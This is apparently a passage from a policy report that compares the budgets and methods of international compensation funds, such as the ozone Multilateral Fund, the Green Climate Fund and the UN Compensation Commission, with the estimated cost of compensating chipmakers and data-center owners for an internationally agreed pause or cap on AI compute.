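The Fund has also paid producers to shut down. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to stop making CFCs, the chemicals that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 2013 it promised China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs, by 2030. It pays in installments, after inspectors confirm that output has fallen. A chip fund could use the same method, but it would need much more money. At its latest rate, Nvidia's data-center business makes $150 million of gross profit about every four hours.

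### The Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. It publishes unusually clear figures on what donors have promised and paid. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) gives these figures through July 31, 2026.

| Funding round | Pledged | Confirmed in signed agreements | Paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | $9.32 billion | $9.31 billion | $9.31 billion |
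| 2020–2023 | $10.00 billion | $9.87 billion | $9.85 billion |
| 2024–2027 | $10.64 billion | $10.01 billion | $5.52 billion |
| **Total** | **$29.96 billion** | **$29.19 billion** | **$24.68 billion** |

Much less has reached projects. By the same date the Green Climate Fund had approved $20.4 billion and paid out $6.9 billion, partly because it releases money as projects progress. Some of the money paid in is also in promissory notes, which the Fund cashes later. A company seeking compensation for lost profit would want a grant, but only 44% of the approved funding is grants, and most of the rest is loans and equity.

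Donors have also canceled or reduced some of their pledges. The Trump administration canceled a US pledge of $3 billion in early 2025, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). In May 2026 the British government announced that it would halve its pledge for the current round, from £1.62 billion to £815 million, although it had signed an agreement for the full amount. GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026) reports that this reduced the round to $9.6 billion, or $2.4 billion a year. Kairos Dela Cruz, who represents civil society groups from developing countries at the Fund's meetings, objected that Britain legally owed the money and that no donor had done this before.

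Exchange rates can also reduce the dollar value of a pledge. Japan promised 165 billion yen for the current round. That was worth $1.22 billion at the rate the Fund uses for its accounts, but $1.05 billion by July 2026, when half of it was still unpaid.

These cuts are a reason to collect the money for a pause fund early. Waiting to see how many chip orders come back would make payments more accurate, but donors might change governments or lose interest in that year or two. Donors could instead pay into an escrow account before the pause begins and take back whatever the fund doesn't need.

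### Two more environmental funds

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) supports projects under several environmental treaties. Like the Multilateral Fund, it pays the extra cost of a project's environmental benefits and leaves the ordinary cost to the country. Donors had pledged over $4.5 billion to its ninth funding round by November 2026, according to the GEF's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*. The round began in July 2026 and lasts four years, so the pledges come to about $1.1 billion a year. Most of the money is still to come.

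The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage helps vulnerable countries with harm that climate change has already caused, so it sounds more like a compensation scheme, but donors contribute voluntarily and have never accepted that they owe compensation. Several governments pledged money as soon as the fund opened in November 2023 (Thwaites, 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*), but few have added much since. Climate Funds Update (2026) puts the total at $817 million, or about $270 million for each of the fund's first three years. The fund invited its first project proposals only in November 2025 and set aside $250 million for them.

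Even modest voluntary targets are hard to meet. Thwaites notes that the Adaptation Fund, another climate fund, aimed to raise $300 million a year and fell short in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### What Iraq paid for invading Kuwait

The UN Compensation Commission handled much larger claims than any of these funds. The Security Council set it up in 1991, after the Gulf War, to decide what Iraq owed to the people, companies and governments it had harmed. Claimants filed about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion. The Commission awarded $52.4 billion, or 15% of the amount claimed, and made the last payment in January 2022.

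People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait needed little proof and received fixed sums of a few thousand dollars, so the Commission cut their claims very little. It cut the large claims from companies and governments much more. Governments asked for about $85 billion for damage to the environment and public health, and received $5.3 billion. Many could not show how much of the damage the invasion had caused. The Commission also checked whether different claimants, such as a company and its owner, were claiming for the same loss.

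Good records helped claimants. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's national oil company for oil it could not produce and sell after Iraqi troops set its wells on fire. Nvidia's claim would be more like this one than like the environmental claims.

The Commission would not pay for the military costs of the coalition that fought Iraq, or for losses caused only by the UN's trade embargo, however good the evidence was. A company that lost its Iraqi customers because of the embargo could recover nothing unless the invasion had separately caused the same loss. This is a bad precedent for chipmakers, because a pause agreed by governments is much more like the embargo than the invasion. The Commission excluded embargo losses even though Iraq, the wrongdoer, financed the entire fund.

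Claimants also received no interest. The oil company won its award in 2000 but waited until 2022 for the last installment, when a dollar bought almost 40% less.

The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The Security Council took 30% of the proceeds at first, then 25% from 2000 and 5% from 2003, with lower rates in the final years. An agreed pause would have no wrongdoer to charge, so the nearest equivalent would be a levy on businesses that gain from the pause. Under a compute cap with strong demand, owners of existing chips could collect more than $70 billion in extra rent, but a levy that took all of it would cover only about a sixth of the low loss estimate.

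In 2026 prices, the Commission paid out roughly $80 billion over 28 years, or $2.9 billion a year. If companies hurt by a compute cap added canceled capex to their lost profits and claimed $1.15 trillion, a fund that cut claims by the same proportion as the Commission did would award about $170 billion. Paying that at the Commission's pace would take nearly 60 years.

### Fuel for North Korea

A closer parallel to a pause is the 1994 deal in which North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors, which could produce plutonium for nuclear weapons. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build it two modern reactors, at an estimated cost of $4.6 billion. Until the first was ready, North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up.

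The oil was therefore compensation for lost output during a freeze. It even covered future output, because two of the three frozen reactors, with nearly all of the planned capacity, were still under construction. Companies with half-finished data centers could cite this as a precedent, but governments agreed to supply the oil because they badly wanted the freeze, and no rule required it.

The consortium's members contributed about $2.5 billion from 1995 to 2005, which is around $4.7 billion in 2026 prices, or $430 million a year. Construction ran years late. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The consortium then stopped its oil shipments, and North Korea restarted its reactor. The consortium abandoned the new reactors in 2006, when they were about a third built. Its members avoided most of the cost because they were paying in stages, but they had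 still spent about $1.5 billion on a site they could not use.

### Two ways to compare the sums

The table below divides three amounts by each fund's annual size:

- the $740 billion that four hyperscalers could spend on capex in 2026, at the top of their plans
- the estimated loss of $417 billion to $1,048 billion under a compute cap
- the $30 billion that a fund paying only incremental costs might owe under the same cap

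All the ratios are calculations, not published figures.

| Fund | Amount per year | Capex ÷ fund | Loss ÷ fund | Incremental cost ÷ fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, 2024–2026 | $0.32 billion | 2,300 | 1,300–3,300 | 93 |
| Multilateral Fund, 2027–2029 | $0.23 billion | 3,200 | 1,800–4,500 | 130 |
| Green Climate Fund, 2024–2027 | $2.4 billion | 310 | 170–440 | 13 |
| Global Environment Facility, 2026–2030 | $1.1 billion | 660 | 370–930 | 27 |
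| Loss and damage fund | $0.27 billion | 2,700 | 1,500–3,800 | 110 |
| UN Compensation Commission | $2.9 billion | 260 | 140–360 | 10 |
| North Korean energy consortium | $0.43 billion | 1,700 | 970–2,400 | 70 |

The capex ratio has little to do with compensation, because capex is spending, not a loss. The ratio also stays the same whatever the treaty forbids. Capex would be 2,300 times the Multilateral Fund's annual budget even if a training-only pause cost the industry almost nothing.

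Capex in this table falls within the range of estimated losses, so the first two ratios are similar. This is a coincidence, because most of the loss is profit that Nvidia and its suppliers would have earned.

A similar calculation would have made the ozone treaty look unaffordable. If the world spends $250 billion a year on refrigerators and air conditioners, that is nearly 800 times the current annual budget of the treaty's Multilateral Fund. But the Fund pays only to change how factories in developing countries make these appliances, not to buy them.

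The loss ratio is better, because both companies and funds would recognize lost profit as a loss. But it still divides everything that companies might lose by budgets that cover only agreed costs. The incremental-cost ratio compares the same kind of cost on both sides, and the Multilateral Fund would still need 93 times its current annual budget. For a training-only pause, where incremental costs might be $5 billion, it would need about 16 times its current annual budget. The Green Climate Fund would need about twice its annual pledges for the same pause, an amount that governments could plausibly raise.

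A treaty fund also wouldn't have to cover losses inside the country that pays for them. Excluding the American share, the loss under a compute cap is roughly $70 billion to $220 billion, or about 30 to 90 times what the Green Climate Fund raises in a year.

### Why the ozone fund could stay small

The Multilateral Fund has been cheap mainly because manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals and go on selling almost the same products. Suppose a factory sells a million refrigerators a year at $200 each. The treaty bans a coolant that costs $1 per refrigerator, the substitute costs $3, and converting the production line costs $3 million. In the first year the factory still sells $200 million of refrigerators, and the fund owes it $5 million. (The numbers are invented.)

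Some manufacturers saved money by replacing CFCs. Many makers of spray cans switched to cheaper propellants, and some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water. The big chemical companies sold the substitutes, so they had less reason to fight the treaty.

Developing countries also had more time to phase out CFCs. CSRwire reports that rich countries had phased out nearly all of theirs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Many of their factories could wait until others had tested the new equipment and brought its price down.

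The same approach now applies to HFCs, coolants that warm the climate but don't harm the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved first-stage plans to reduce them in 91 countries for $174.5 million, an average of less than $2 million per country. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, although substitutes have advanced faster for some uses and regions than for others.

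Data-center owners and memory makers have substitutes of their own, in inference and ordinary memory, so their estimated losses are fairly small.

Under a compute cap, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would have no comparable substitute for their AI business. The markets for gaming and phone chips could not grow enough in a year to replace it. The cap would limit the product itself, as if the ozone treaty had capped the number of refrigerators instead of banning an ingredient in them. Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers account for $386 billion of the $417 billion low estimate.

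If the treaty required AI chips to contain hardware that lets inspectors check their use, owners would have to replace older chips. Nvidia could then recover some of its lost sales without any growth in total computing power. But the owners would have to pay for the new chips, so the fund might compensate them instead. Nvidia would also need to have the design ready, which would be difficult within a one-year pause.

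### The climate finance goal

Governments have promised much larger sums outside treaty funds. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, they set a goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Estimates for a compute cap range from 1.4 to 3.5 times that goal, but the incremental costs under a cap would be a tenth of the goal. According to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF Reform Journey*, governments have also called for at least $1.3 trillion a year from all sources by 2035. That is more than the estimated cost of even a production halt.

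The $300 billion is a target for many separate flows of money, and no board decides claims against the whole amount. *The Global Climate Finance Architecture* (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, 2026) points out that the target does not specify how much must come from developed countries' public budgets. Loans and private investment attracted by public money both count toward it. The Green Climate Fund's $2.4 billion a year is less than 1% of the target.

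Governments also gave themselves eleven years to reach that goal. Their earlier goal, set in 2009, was $100 billion a year by 2020, and they reached it two years late. A supplier that lost most of its orders in a pause couldn't wait that long for compensation.

Loans might nevertheless work better for a pause than for many climate projects, because much of the loss could be temporary. If all postponed orders returned a year late, the loss under a compute cap would be only $53 billion, although companies would still be short of several hundred billion dollars during the pause. Governments could lend companies what they need to keep staff and factories ready, and collect the money when orders resume. Governments would bear the risk that some orders never return, but a loan that companies mostly repay is easier to finance than a grant of the same size.
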